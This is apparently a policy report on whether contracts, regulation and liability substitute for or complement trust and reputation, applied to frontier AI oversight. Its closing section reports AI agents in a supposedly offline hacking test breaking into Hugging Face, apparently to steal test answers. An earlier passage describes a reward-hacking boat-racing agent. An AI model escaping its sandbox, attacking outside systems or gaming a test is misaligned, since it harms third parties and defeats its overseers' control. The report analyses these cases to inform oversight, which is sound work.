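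Better courts were associated with more trade credit, but less strongly where they also gave the parties a workable fallback, which gives both theories some support. Gil and Zanarone call the evidence suggestive, with obvious problems in measurement and in separating cause from effect. Suppliers can also sue over unpaid trade credit, so some of the increase may reflect confidence in the courts rather than greater trust in customers.

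### Evidence from business contracts

The best-known evidence that formal and informal enforcement reinforce each other is the survey by Poppo and Zenger, in which customised contracts, relational governance (trust and norms such as sharing information) and better results tended to occur together. The contracts and the relational governance had distinct origins, so a common cause is less likely to explain why they occurred together.

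Ryall and Sampson (2009), in *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared 52 contracts for joint technology development in telecommunications and microelectronics. Firms that made such deals frequently, whether with the same partner or with others, wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties.

An earlier version of the analysis, *Do Prior Alliances Influence Alliance Contract Structure?* (Ryall and Sampson, 2006), gave a more complicated result. Ryall and Sampson checked contracts from US securities filings for 1991 to 2000 for six kinds of detail, including technical specifications, deadlines for each stage and the number of staff each side would contribute. Firms wrote more detailed contracts if they had worked together before, but less detailed ones if they had another alliance with the same partner running at the same time.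 One interpretation is that past alliances teach firms to write detailed contracts cheaply, while a second current alliance discourages cheating because a firm that cheats in one alliance puts the other at risk.

Informal enforcement depends on what the parties could still lose, so the current alliance is the better measure of it, and the current alliance was associated with less formality. The sample was also small, with only 52 contracts, of which 14 were between firms that had worked together before. The drilling study that pointed towards substitutes covered 1,476 projects. Gil and Zanarone add that Kalnins and Mayer (2004) found similar results in contracts for information technology services, a field close to the one in which Poppo and Zenger found complements.

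Cao and Lumineau (2015) pooled 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations in *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance*. Relationships with more contractual governance tended to have more trust and stronger relational norms, and the three jointly improved outcomes. This counts against the claim that contracts usually destroy trust. It is weaker evidence that contracts and trust make each other more effective, because the joint improvement could come from each adding its own separate benefit.

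### The well-managed firm problem

All these findings face the objection that some unmeasured circumstance, such as good management, favoured both practices.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, a contract adds 5 to the result of a deal, trust adds 5, and neither affects the value of the other. Good management adds another 10. The 20 well-managed firms all use both contracts and trust, while the other 80 are split evenly among firms that use both, only contracts, only trust, or neither.

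| Mechanisms in use | Number of firms | Well-managed firms among them | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract only | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Trust only | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 40 | 20 | 15 |

A researcher who cannot observe the quality of management will find that contracts add 10 where there is trust (15 − 5) and 5 where there is none (5 − 0). Contracts and trust therefore look like complements, although the example assumes that they do not interact. The pattern of use wrongly suggests the same thing, since two thirds of the firms with trust have a contract, compared with half of the firms without trust.

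Athey and Stern show that different statistical procedures can produce similar biases in this situation, so agreement among them is not very reassuring. Pooling many studies likewise gives a more precise estimate but does not remove a bias they share. Athey and Stern propose finding something that affects which practices a firm adopts but is unrelated to the hidden benefits the firm gets from them.

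*Order with Some Law* (Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger, 2004) reports an experiment that varied the amount of repeat dealing between participants and the cost of contracts. Contracts that enforced some parts of a deal also helped participants to honor the parts that no contract could cover. Participants showed signs of reciprocity, and the researchers found no evidence that contracts replaced it. Because the researchers set the conditions, good management cannot explain the result.

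The objection therefore does not apply to this experiment, though it does apply to Poppo and Zenger's survey, Ryall and Sampson's contract comparison and Cao and Lumineau's pooled correlations. But contracts in the experiment were particularly important when repeated dealing was unlikely. If repeated dealing counts as the informal mechanism, contracts are a substitute for it under the strict test, because they add more where it is weaker. The finding is a better fit for Zenger's view that contracts matter most at the start of a relationship than for a general claim that law and reputation are complements.

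Among the studies of actual firms, the drilling study addresses the objection most seriously, by using instrumental variables, and its results suggest that formal and informal enforcement are substitutes. This is compatible with the experiment's result, because the drilling study examined which contracts companies chose, while the experiment examined how people behaved under them. A company may need less formality with a familiar partner even if a contract would make that partner more reliable.

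Other research suggests that whether formal and informal enforcement reinforce each other depends on the people involved. *Law, Informal Institutions and Trust* (2015) reviews evidence from whole economies, firms and laboratories, and concludes that formal legal mechanisms normally substitute for trust. Exceptions include cases where people regard the mechanisms as legitimate, or where a diverse population lacks strong shared norms of fairness. Poppo and Zenger doubted that their result would hold in countries without a cultural and legal commitment to formal contracts. In *Formal control and social control in domestic and international buyer–supplier relationships* (2010), Li, Xie and colleagues accordingly expected the two kinds of control to be substitutes between Chinese firms and complements between Chinese and foreign firms.

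Buyers and suppliers in the same relationship may also differ on whether formal and informal enforcement reinforce each other. Um and Oh (2020), in *The interplay of governance mechanisms in supply chain collaboration and performance*, surveyed 150 matched pairs of buyers and suppliers in South Korea. Contracts and relational governance were complements in their effect on collaboration in the buyers' answers, but substitutes in the suppliers'. Poppo and Zenger studied the purchase of services, and much other research also takes the buyer's perspective. An AI developer under outside scrutiny is in a position more like the supplier's, so the existing studies may overstate how welcome developers would find formal checks.

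### Persuasion backed by punishment

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied similar reasoning to public regulators in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Some firms want to comply and will resent an inspector who treats them as cheats. Others comply only when it is profitable, and will take advantage of an inspector who never punishes. A regulator often cannot tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with, so Ayres and Braithwaite advise it to start with persuasion and use harsher measures if that fails.

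Ayres and Braithwaite picture the available measures as a pyramid. It rises from persuasion at the base, where most cases end, through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of the firm's licence, to permanent loss of the licence at the top. A firm that begins to cooperate can move back down. The regulator seldom uses the most severe penalties, but a firm that knows about them has good reason to listen to a warning. Starting gently also makes a later penalty look fairer, and leaves the regulator more time for firms that will not cooperate.

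Ayres and Braithwaite also describe enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. California's SB 53 is similar, but does not require a regulator to approve the rules first.

Escalation works poorly if violations are hard to detect. Suppose a developer saves 10 a year by skipping a safeguard. The regulator only issues a warning for the first violation it discovers, but the penalty for the next would be too large to risk. A developer that cares only about money will skip the safeguard until the regulator discovers it, and then comply. If the chance of discovery is 0.2 a year, discovery takes five years on average and the developer saves an average of 50. An audit that raises the chance to 0.4 cuts the average time to two and a half years and the average saving to 25.

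A regulator that begins with persuasion also has to tolerate the harm from early violations. An inspector can give a factory time to replace a missing guard rail, but the same patience is much riskier if one failure could cause a catastrophe. The most severe penalty must be believable, too. If hospitals and government agencies depend on a developer's models, officials may hesitate to shut the developer down, and a developer that knows this may ignore their warnings.

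### Trust but verify

In California, the idea is known as "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted as the basis for its policy principles. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how SB 53 puts the idea into practice. The state trusts developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their safeguards work.

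The approach responds to what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Officials who regulate early may lock in ineffective rules because AI changes quickly, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. Disclosure under a flexible law gives officials evidence for writing better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

"Trust" here means letting developers choose their methods, not assuming that they are honest. Verification makes that freedom safer to grant, and developers' disclosures give officials something specific to verify. How much officials can verify depends partly on how detailed the safety frameworks are, and Singer and colleagues list that level of detail among the choices California still has to make. They also say the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.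 So far, the state has done more to give developers this freedom than to build the means to check how they use it.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gives a more general account in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He argues that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that developers are doing so. The standards define what counts as safe enough, and the evidence lets governments, the public and rival developers check whether a developer is meeting them. Brundage includes rivals because developers that suspect each other of cutting corners may cut corners themselves.

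In the notation of the example, a developer keeps a safeguard if

p × q × (L + R) ≥ S.

Clear standards raise p, the chance that people who discover the omission agree that it is a breach. Better evidence raises q, the chance that they discover it. Incentives determine L + R, the loss that follows. The expected loss is the product of these three factors, so a large improvement in one can achieve little if another is close to zero. For example, if the total penalty is 60 and discovery is certain, but the standard is so vague that p = 0.1, the expected loss is only 6, which is less than the 10 the developer saves by skipping the safeguard.

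Brundage divides the evidence into voluntary or compulsory transparency, assessment by outsiders, and protection for whistleblowers. Protection can make the absence of a report informative. Suppose nobody makes false reports, and an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is hiding a serious violation. If protection is so weak that an insider would report a real violation only 10 percent of the time, hearing nothing lowers the outsider's estimate only to about 28 percent. If stronger protection raises that reporting rate to 80 percent, the estimate falls to about 8 percent.

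Brundage's preferred incentive is a US federal law with fines for violating specific standards, along with encouragement to report mistakes honestly. He also wants pressure from insurers, investors, corporate customers and government purchasing, because a company may care about some of these more than others. These pressures can substitute for one another. If insurers already charge careless developers enough to change their behaviour, a fine adds little, but it becomes valuable if the insurers misjudge the risk. But none of these pressures can make up for a missing standard or missing evidence.

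## The view that the right combination depends on the task

Oil companies tended to write weaker contracts with drillers they knew well, while buyers of information services combined detailed contracts with close relationships. Some scholars consider these findings consistent because the firms were buying different things. They hold that features of the work determine which kinds of enforcement can succeed, and so whether adding one makes another more or less useful. If they are right, whether law and reputation are substitutes depends on the kind of work the law is meant to control.

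### Frequency, uncertainty and dedicated investment

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, sorted business deals by how uncertain the future is, how often the deal recurs, and how much the parties invest in things that have little value outside the relationship. He thought the investments probably mattered most. A supplier that builds a special machine for one customer's component cannot use it for anyone else, and the customer would struggle to find another source. Even if the customer could choose from many suppliers at first, the two now depend on each other. No contract covers every future event, so each surprise gives both sides a reason to haggle. A general clause promising to behave responsibly would solve the problem if everyone honoured it, but Williamson pointed out that such clauses are unenforceable.

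The investment can also be knowledge. Williamson borrows an example from Michael Polanyi, who watched a machine for blowing lamp bulbs in Hungary go a year without producing one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany.

Williamson then matched deals to three types of contracting described by the legal scholar Ian Macneil, assuming a moderate level of uncertainty throughout.

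| | Standard goods | Customised goods or dedicated investments |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional deals | Ordinary contract, with courts as the remedy (standard equipment) | Contract with outside help to settle disputes, such as an arbitrator (customised equipment, a new plant) |
| Recurring deals | Ordinary contract, with courts as the remedy (standard materials) | Ongoing relationship with its own norms and procedures (customised materials) |

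A buyer of standard goods can switch suppliers, so an elaborate arrangement would be wasteful. Custom work needs more support, but a special arrangement is expensive to set up and worthwhile only if the parties use it often. Arbitration suits the cases in between. An arbitrator can interrupt a witness to ask the parties to explain their trade, and is more likely than a court to expect them to finish the contract.

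A relationship with enough at stake can survive even when the law is against it. Williamson retells Charles Babbage's story of an English manufacturer during the Napoleonic Wars, when continental ports were closed to British goods, with heavy penalties for breaking the ban. The manufacturer kept filling orders from a German trading house. The order letters were in a familiar hand but signed with only a Christian name or not at all, and every payment arrived as agreed. Babbage attributed this to the firms' established character. Williamson suspected that they had also made investments in each other that would have been costly to abandon.

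He aims throughout to minimise the total cost of producing and trading. That is a sensible goal for two firms dealing with each other, but it offers little guidance on a safety promise made to people outside the deal.

### Can anyone measure the result or check the process?

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, began with a puzzling contrast between the purchasing department and the warehouse in a company's parts-supply division. The purchasing department's 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse needed about 1,400 people, including some 150 managers, to store and ship the parts. A purchasing agent could ask three or four manufacturers for a price without studying how any of them made the part. The warehouse foremen could not rely on competing prices in this way, so they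 watched people work, checked each worker's daily output and enforced written rules.

Ouchi concluded that the right form of control depends on whether anyone can measure the results and whether anyone understands the process that produces them.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Results measurable | Control by output or by behaviour (Apollo moon programme) | Control by output (fashion boutique) |
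| Results hard to measure | Control by behaviour (tin-can plant) | Control by shared norms (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, if every machine and worker follows the correct steps, the cans will be good and nobody needs to inspect them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can track each buyer's sales, profits and markdowns. The Apollo programme could have been controlled by checking either the steps or the results, since engineers could specify each step and everyone would know whether the capsule came back. It relied on hundreds of ground controllers watching every step, because even one failure would have been too expensive.

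A research laboratory has neither option. No set of rules guarantees a discovery, and its value may take decades to become clear. The company therefore hires people whose long training has taught them scientific values, and reinforces them through seminars, conferences and publication. Ouchi calls this "clan" control. He warns that it works poorly when staff turnover is high and can go seriously wrong before anyone corrects it. But explicit monitoring also has a drawback, because it offends people's sense of autonomy and may leave them doing only what they must. They then need even closer supervision, which is a form of crowding out.

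Ouchi's examples illustrate the table but do not test it. An earlier study by Ouchi and Maguire covered employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output were independent rather than substitutes. Managers watched behaviour where they knew which steps led to the result, as the table implies. They seemed to measure output when they had to show others evidence of performance, which is not the reason the table gives. A company under pressure to prove itself may therefore produce figures whether or not they measure what matters.

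Clan control is also hard to use for assurance. A laboratory's shared values protect the public only if they include public safety, and Ouchi notes that an outsider cannot quickly learn a clan's rules.

### Rewards that pull effort away

Measuring only part of a job can be worse than measuring none of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. This might make teachers work harder, but critics feared teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

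Suppose, for example, that a builder renovating a house is willing to work 10 hours a week for a fixed wage and to divide them as the homeowner asks. The builder spends some hours on careful workmanship, which nobody can measure, and the rest on finishing quickly, which anyone can measure. The value of a week's work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, since a fast but careless job is worthless.

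| Pay | Hours on workmanship | Hours on speed | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fixed wage plus a bonus for speed | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The bonus gets the builder to work two more hours but ruins the renovation. Only time spent on speed earns the extra money, so a builder who finds speed and workmanship equally tiring puts every hour into speed, even if the bonus is tiny.

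The conflict is usually less extreme. Let B₁ be the value of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and d the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. If the measurement is free of error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit reduces to

reward = B₁ − d × B₂.

With B₁ = 4 and B₂ = 6, the best reward is 4 if the tasks do not compete (d = 0) and 1 if each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work (d = 0.5). At d = 0.75 it is −0.5, so the employer should not reward the measured task at all, even though the task is useful and is measured perfectly. If the tasks help each other (d = −0.5), the best reward rises to 7. The formula applies only to people who would do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, perhaps because they take pride in it.

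A fine has the same effect on effort as a bonus. If a regulator fines firms for filing safety reports late but cannot judge the quality of the analysis, staff have good reason to file quickly and put less thought into the analysis. The regulator could lower the fine. It could also start checking the analysis, which would make a large fine for lateness safer to use. The fine and the quality check are then complements. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. An employer can also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, or restrict the activities that compete for a worker's time.

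Construction contracts fit the theory. Penalties for late completion are common in commercial building but rare in home renovation, where delays can be just as disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge that it could also arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify the penalty.

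### Two kinds of uncertainty

Williamson treated uncertainty as a single feature. Carson, Madhok and Tao (2006), in *Uncertainty, Opportunism, And Governance*, divided it into volatility and ambiguity. Conditions are volatile if they keep changing, and ambiguous if the parties cannot agree on what is happening or what it means for them. They studied 125 relationships in which organisations carried out research and development for new products. Relational contracts continued to restrain opportunism under volatility but did so less well under ambiguity. Formal contracts continued to restrain it under ambiguity but were less effective under volatility.

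A likely reason is that partners who trust each other can adjust when circumstances change, while written terms go out of date. When circumstances are ambiguous, written terms help settle honest disagreements, as they did for the innovative Californian firms. Another possible explanation is that better-managed firms chose the more suitable arrangement.

The finding affects the test of complements. Suppose, for simplicity, that formal contracts fail completely under volatility, that relational contracts fail completely under ambiguity, and that a project succeeds (1) only if at least one mechanism works in every phase.

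| Conditions during the project | Neither | Formal only | Relational only | Both | How the two interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Substitutes |
| Volatile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No interaction |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No interaction |
| Volatile in one phase, ambiguous in another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Complements |

The same two mechanisms are substitutes in an easy project and complements in a difficult one. An average across the four kinds of project would depend on how many of each were in the sample.

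*Uncertainty and Compensation Design in Strategic Inter-Firm Contracts* analyses 455 outsourcing contracts worth more than $15 million each and argues that volatility and ambiguity both make fixed-price contracts less attractive. Ambiguity makes it hard to specify in advance what should happen if circumstances change. This suggests that formal contracts are less robust to ambiguity than Carson and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, because a contract can be hard to write and still useful once it exists, and a fixed price is only one kind of formal term.

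The style of the contract may also matter. Petersen and Østergaard (2018) argue in *Reconciling contracts and relational governance through strategic contracting* that manufacturers' contracts with foreign distributors tend to resemble prenuptial agreements. In their theory, trust substitutes for these conventional contracts but complements contracts designed to strengthen the collaboration.

### The rest of the bundle

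So far the comparisons have involved two mechanisms at a time, but most organisations face many. Researchers who study how shareholders control executives call the whole set a governance bundle, and argue that the value of each mechanism depends on the others. Ward, Brown and Rodriguez (2009), in *Governance Bundles, Firm Performance, and the Substitutability and Complementarity of Governance Mechanisms*, propose that it also depends on how well the firm is doing. The interests of managers and shareholders tend to diverge more when a firm performs badly, and monitoring by large investors can then complement monitoring by the board. The paper is theoretical, so this prediction still needs testing.

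Misangyi and Acharya (2014), in *Substitutes or Complements*, recorded ten governance practices at 1,135 listed American firms in 2005 and found six combinations that were consistently associated with high profits in 2006. Each included some financial incentive for the chief executive, some monitoring inside the firm and some from outside. The most useful outside pressure depended on who chaired the board. If the chief executive did, the threat of a takeover mattered more; if somebody else did, a large independent shareholder was usually important. An independent board with none of the other mechanisms was associated with profits that were not high, although many reformers regard board independence as a remedy in itself.

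Misangyi and Acharya also recount an earlier argument by Milgrom and Roberts that the right combination depends on the task. Incentives and monitoring can be substitutes only if someone can accurately measure either the manager's effort or its results. If measurement is poor, each makes the other more effective.

The best-fitting set of combinations accounted for only 16 percent of the high-profit group, so most high-profit firms succeeded in ways the combinations did not capture. The method also shows which practices occur together in these firms, but does not measure whether one practice strengthens another. High profit is a poor proxy for safety, since a firm can make money by leaving other people to bear its risks.

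### Rules that cannot cover everything

Some of these ideas carry over to writing safety requirements. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a co-author of the Californian interview study, compare contracts with the objectives that designers give to AI systems. They describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, which learned to circle the targets and never finish the race. They regard such gaps in objectives as routine. People writing contracts cannot foresee every event either, and cannot prove some important facts to a judge. They may also leave gaps on purpose, to renegotiate later or to let a third party with better information decide.

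The main example is a worker paid for each box moved across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. Custom and law fill this gap in the contract, and the worker expects that breaking the vase would mean paying for it or losing future jobs. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

This work concerns the design of AI, but by analogy a regulator cannot remove every gap in a rule by adding text. A short requirement to take reasonable care may be enough where custom fills in the details, but in a new field the rule also has to specify who will interpret it and how they will revise it. The multitask argument also implies that a regulator may do better to leave out an easily measured requirement if it would draw effort away from an important one that nobody can measure.

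### A checklist of six features

These theories yield six questions to ask about any task before choosing how to enforce promises about it.

| Feature | Question | Consequence for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Can an outsider soon measure the outcome that matters? | If so, penalties can depend on results. If not, strong penalties tied to a partial measure may backfire. |
| Observable process | Do experts know which steps work, and can an outsider see whether the firm followed them? | If so, inspection is useful. If not, more depends on the selection of people and on shared norms. |
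| Who bears the harm | Do customers suffer from a failure, or do other people? | Customers can leave. Others need the law or public pressure. |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the damage? | If not, checks must come before the harm. |
| Repetition | Will the same parties deal with each other again? | If so, they have future business to lose. |
| Speed of change | Do methods and risks change faster than rules? | If so, fixed rules go out of date, and firms need ways to revise them. |

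Measurable results and observable process come from Ouchi, and Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the danger of measuring only part of a task. Reversibility comes from the Apollo case. Repetition is what Williamson calls frequency, and speed of change corresponds to volatility. Who bears the harm is an addition, because these theories are mainly about people who work for or deal with each other. The list leaves out dedicated investment because such investment mostly affects whether two partners can leave each other, which matters less to an outsider at risk.

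The next table applies the questions to three familiar activities. The answers are judgements about a typical case.

| | Restaurant hygiene | Factory emissions | Management consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Partly, because illness may appear days later | Yes, for known pollutants | Poorly |
| Observable process | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly customers | Mostly neighbours | Mostly the client |
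| Reversibility | Usually | Varies by pollutant | Often |
| Repetition | High for local diners | Continuous, but neighbours buy nothing | High for regular clients |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fairly slow | A new problem each time |

Diners can taste stale food but cannot see the temperature of the refrigerator, which an inspector can check in minutes. The checklist therefore suggests inspecting kitchens and publishing the results. Inspection and reputation are complements here, as audits and reputation were in the earlier example. This works less well near a tourist attraction, where few diners would return anyway, so fines matter more there.

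An instrument in a factory's chimney can measure its emissions, so a regulator can set a limit and let the factory choose how to meet it. Publishing the readings may do little by itself, because the factory's customers don't breathe its smoke and may live far away. The law therefore has to supply most of the penalty. If a pollutant stays in the soil for decades, a fine comes too late, so the regulator also needs to check storage tanks and filters beforehand.

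A consultant's client rarely knows how the business would have done without the advice. A bonus for cost savings would encourage cuts that look good this year even if they harm the company later. Under the checklist, a simple contract, professional norms and the prospect of further work suit consulting best. A public inspector would add little, since the client bears most of the harm and can hire someone else. Unlike any of the three activities, frontier AI combines poorly measured results with severe harm to outsiders.

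### Could the theory be wrong?

This flexibility exposes the checklist to an objection that Williamson reported at the start of his 1979 article. The economist Stanley Fischer complained of a suspicion that "almost anything can be rationalized by invoking suitably specified transaction costs". Six yes-or-no answers distinguish 64 kinds of task, enough to give almost every well-studied industry its own category. The answers are also open to argument. A researcher can explain strict restaurant inspection by the delay before illness appears, or a lack of inspection by diners' ability to notice bad food and stay away.

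*Bundles of Firm Corporate Governance Practices* reports that several different combinations of governance practices lead to high performance within the same national system. This makes the problem worse, because if many combinations can succeed, an observer can call almost any of them a good fit.

Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, calls for a "discriminating match", in which the theorist must specify which transactions go with which arrangements, so that evidence can prove the match wrong. Anderson and Schmittlein, whose findings Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise, studied why some electronics firms employed their own sales staff and others used independent agents. The difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor, as the multitask theory implies. Training specific to one firm, a kind of investment that Williamson emphasised, had no significant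 effect, which shows that such claims can fail. The findings already existed when Holmstrom and Milgrom published their model, so they support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

A fairer test would start with predictions recorded in advance. Suppose some regions acquire cheap instruments for measuring a pollutant that inspectors could previously only estimate, while similar regions do not. The checklist predicts that regulators with the instruments will shift from rules about equipment to limits on emissions. It also predicts that equipment inspections and emissions penalties will become closer substitutes in those regions but not elsewhere. An extra inspection there should prevent less pollution than before, because penalties for measured emissions already give factories a reason to maintain their equipment. Confirming only the first prediction would not show how well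 the mechanisms work, since regulators might have been following fashion. If extra inspections prevented as much pollution as before, or lost their value equally in regions without the instruments, the checklist would be wrong about measurement, the feature on which its theories most agree.

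## Can liability and courts replace inspection in advance?

A regulator can check a factory's storage tank before it leaks, or a court can make the owner pay for the damage afterwards. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, needs no inspectors and few detailed rules. A firm that expects to pay has a financial reason to prevent the harm and can look for the cheapest way to do it. Liability therefore appeals to people who doubt that officials can write good rules for a technology as new as frontier AI. But it changes what a firm does only if the firm expects to pay, and firms often have good reason to expect that they won't pay for the largest harms.

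### Knowledge, money, lawsuits and costs

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) reduces the choice between liability and safety rules to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Firms tend to understand their own work better than officials do, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to inspection in advance. An official who misjudges the risk, or the price of a safeguard, will ask too much of some firms and too little of others. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law and AI, makes this argument about AI companies, saying that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Shavell allowed an exception for dangers that take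 expensive research to understand, since a public agency can do the research once for everyone.

The effect of liability also depends on the firm's own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compares this problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win. If several developers build equally dangerous models but estimate the danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate will see the least reason to wait, so liability will be weakest for the developer that most needs restraint. A rule that binds every developer does not depend on those estimates.

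Liability also costs less to run than inspection, as long as accidents are rare. Suppose that inspecting six developers costs $10 million each a year, or $600 million over a decade. If only one accident happens in that time and the lawsuit costs $100 million, liability saves $500 million. The advantage disappears if accidents are common enough to cause frequent lawsuits.

The other two considerations favour regulation. A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and it pays nothing if nobody sues. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made the model.

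Shavell therefore recommended using liability and regulation together for many hazards. A regulator can set a minimum for firms that might go bankrupt or escape a lawsuit, and liability gives other firms a reason to exceed that minimum.

### A $5 billion firm and a $100 billion harm

Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year (0.5 percent of $100 billion), so it is well worth its cost.

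The developer's owners, however, would lose only their $5 billion company in a disaster, because they don't have to pay the remaining $95 billion themselves. Even if a lawsuit is certain to succeed, the safeguard saves them only 0.5 percent of $5 billion, or $25 million a year, so they are $75 million a year better off without it. Raising the damages to $200 billion would not change this, because the owners would still lose only the company.

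In general, a developer that cares only about money pays for a safeguard if

s × d × min(H, W) ≥ c,

where s is the chance that victims sue successfully, d is the reduction in the risk, H is the harm, W is what the developer is worth and c is the cost of the safeguard. Here, with s = 1, the developer would have to be worth at least $20 billion. If victims succeed only half the time, it would have to be worth $40 billion. Liability can therefore work even on a company that could pay only a fifth of the damage, provided that the safeguard is cheap enough and a lawsuit likely enough.

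The limit applies to reputational losses as well. The report's first worked example added legal and reputational losses together, but a company's market value already includes its reputation. Once damages have taken all $5 billion, losing customers cannot add to the owners' loss. For very large harms, legal and reputational penalties therefore substitute for each other, and even together they are not sufficient. Executives who fear prison or public disgrace have more to lose than the value of the shares, so the limit is less strict for them than for shareholders.

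Penalties for a missing safeguard avoid much of this difficulty because they do not have to equal the damage from a disaster. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance each year of noticing the omission, a fine of $200 million makes the safeguard worth its price, and a company worth $5 billion can pay that fine. Inspection in advance thus replaces a rare liability too large for the company to pay with a more likely fine that it can afford, but only if the inspectors know which safeguards to look for.

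### When nobody knows what a court will require

For most activities, American law makes a firm pay for harm only if it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, plaintiffs have to identify a well-established precaution that the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the harm. Strict liability makes a firm pay however careful it was, and applies to a few activities considered abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous too, but note that judges rarely add new activities to this category.

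In a new field, the meaning of "reasonable care" is uncertain. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that a firm unsure of the legal standard may take too little care, and that a safety rule can correct the shortfall. The rule and liability are then complements, and the best rule is less strict than it would be without liability.

In an illustrative example, a developer that can pay any damages chooses between no care, partial care and full care. Full care is best for society because the cost of precautions plus expected harm is $45 million, compared with $55 million and $60 million for the other two options.

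| Care taken | Cost of care | Expected harm | Developer's total if courts clearly require full care | Chance of paying if the standard is unclear | Developer's total if the standard is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Partial | 15 | 40 | 55 | 30% | 27 |
| Full | 25 | 20 | 25 | 5% | 26 |

If courts clearly require full care, the developer takes it because its total falls to 25. Liability alone then prevents 40 of expected harm. A rule requiring partial care would prevent 20 without liability but adds nothing when liability is in place, so liability and the rule are substitutes.

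If the standard is unclear, the developer takes no care, because it has a good chance of escaping payment and its total cost is only 24, so liability alone prevents nothing. If a regulator then requires partial care, the developer's total cost is 27 with partial care and 26 with full care, so it goes beyond the rule to avoid a lawsuit. The rule adds 20 without liability and 40 with it, so the two are complements. The regulator does not need to know that full care is best to get this result.

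Uncertainty can also lead firms to take too much care. If a little extra effort makes a finding of negligence much less likely, they may overspend, and a minimum standard cannot prevent that. The example also holds only if the developer can pay the damages, since a developer worth only 5 would ignore most of them.

Rules can also make the legal standard clearer. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, while following the rule usually helps a firm but doesn't guarantee that it wins. A rule can thus raise the chance that a careless developer pays damages, even if the regulator never learns of the breach. But negligence law may discourage companies from studying their own risks, because a written warning can become evidence against them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could respond by requiring companies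 to investigate and document the risks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the most informative case so far, began with a test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran agents on two of its most advanced models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The company had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Hundreds of agents took part in the break-in, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

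Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from fifteen attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. It announced this on 21 July, and on 26 August it published a technical report alongside an independent one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. No regulator or auditor discovered the attack or disclosed OpenAI's part in it.

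This complicates the argument that firms know their own risks best. OpenAI surely knew more about its models than any official did, but it didn't know what the models were doing that week. The threat of liability won't work well on a company that cannot see the danger. It might still have encouraged OpenAI to invest in better monitoring beforehand, but only if the company had expected monitoring to be the weak point.

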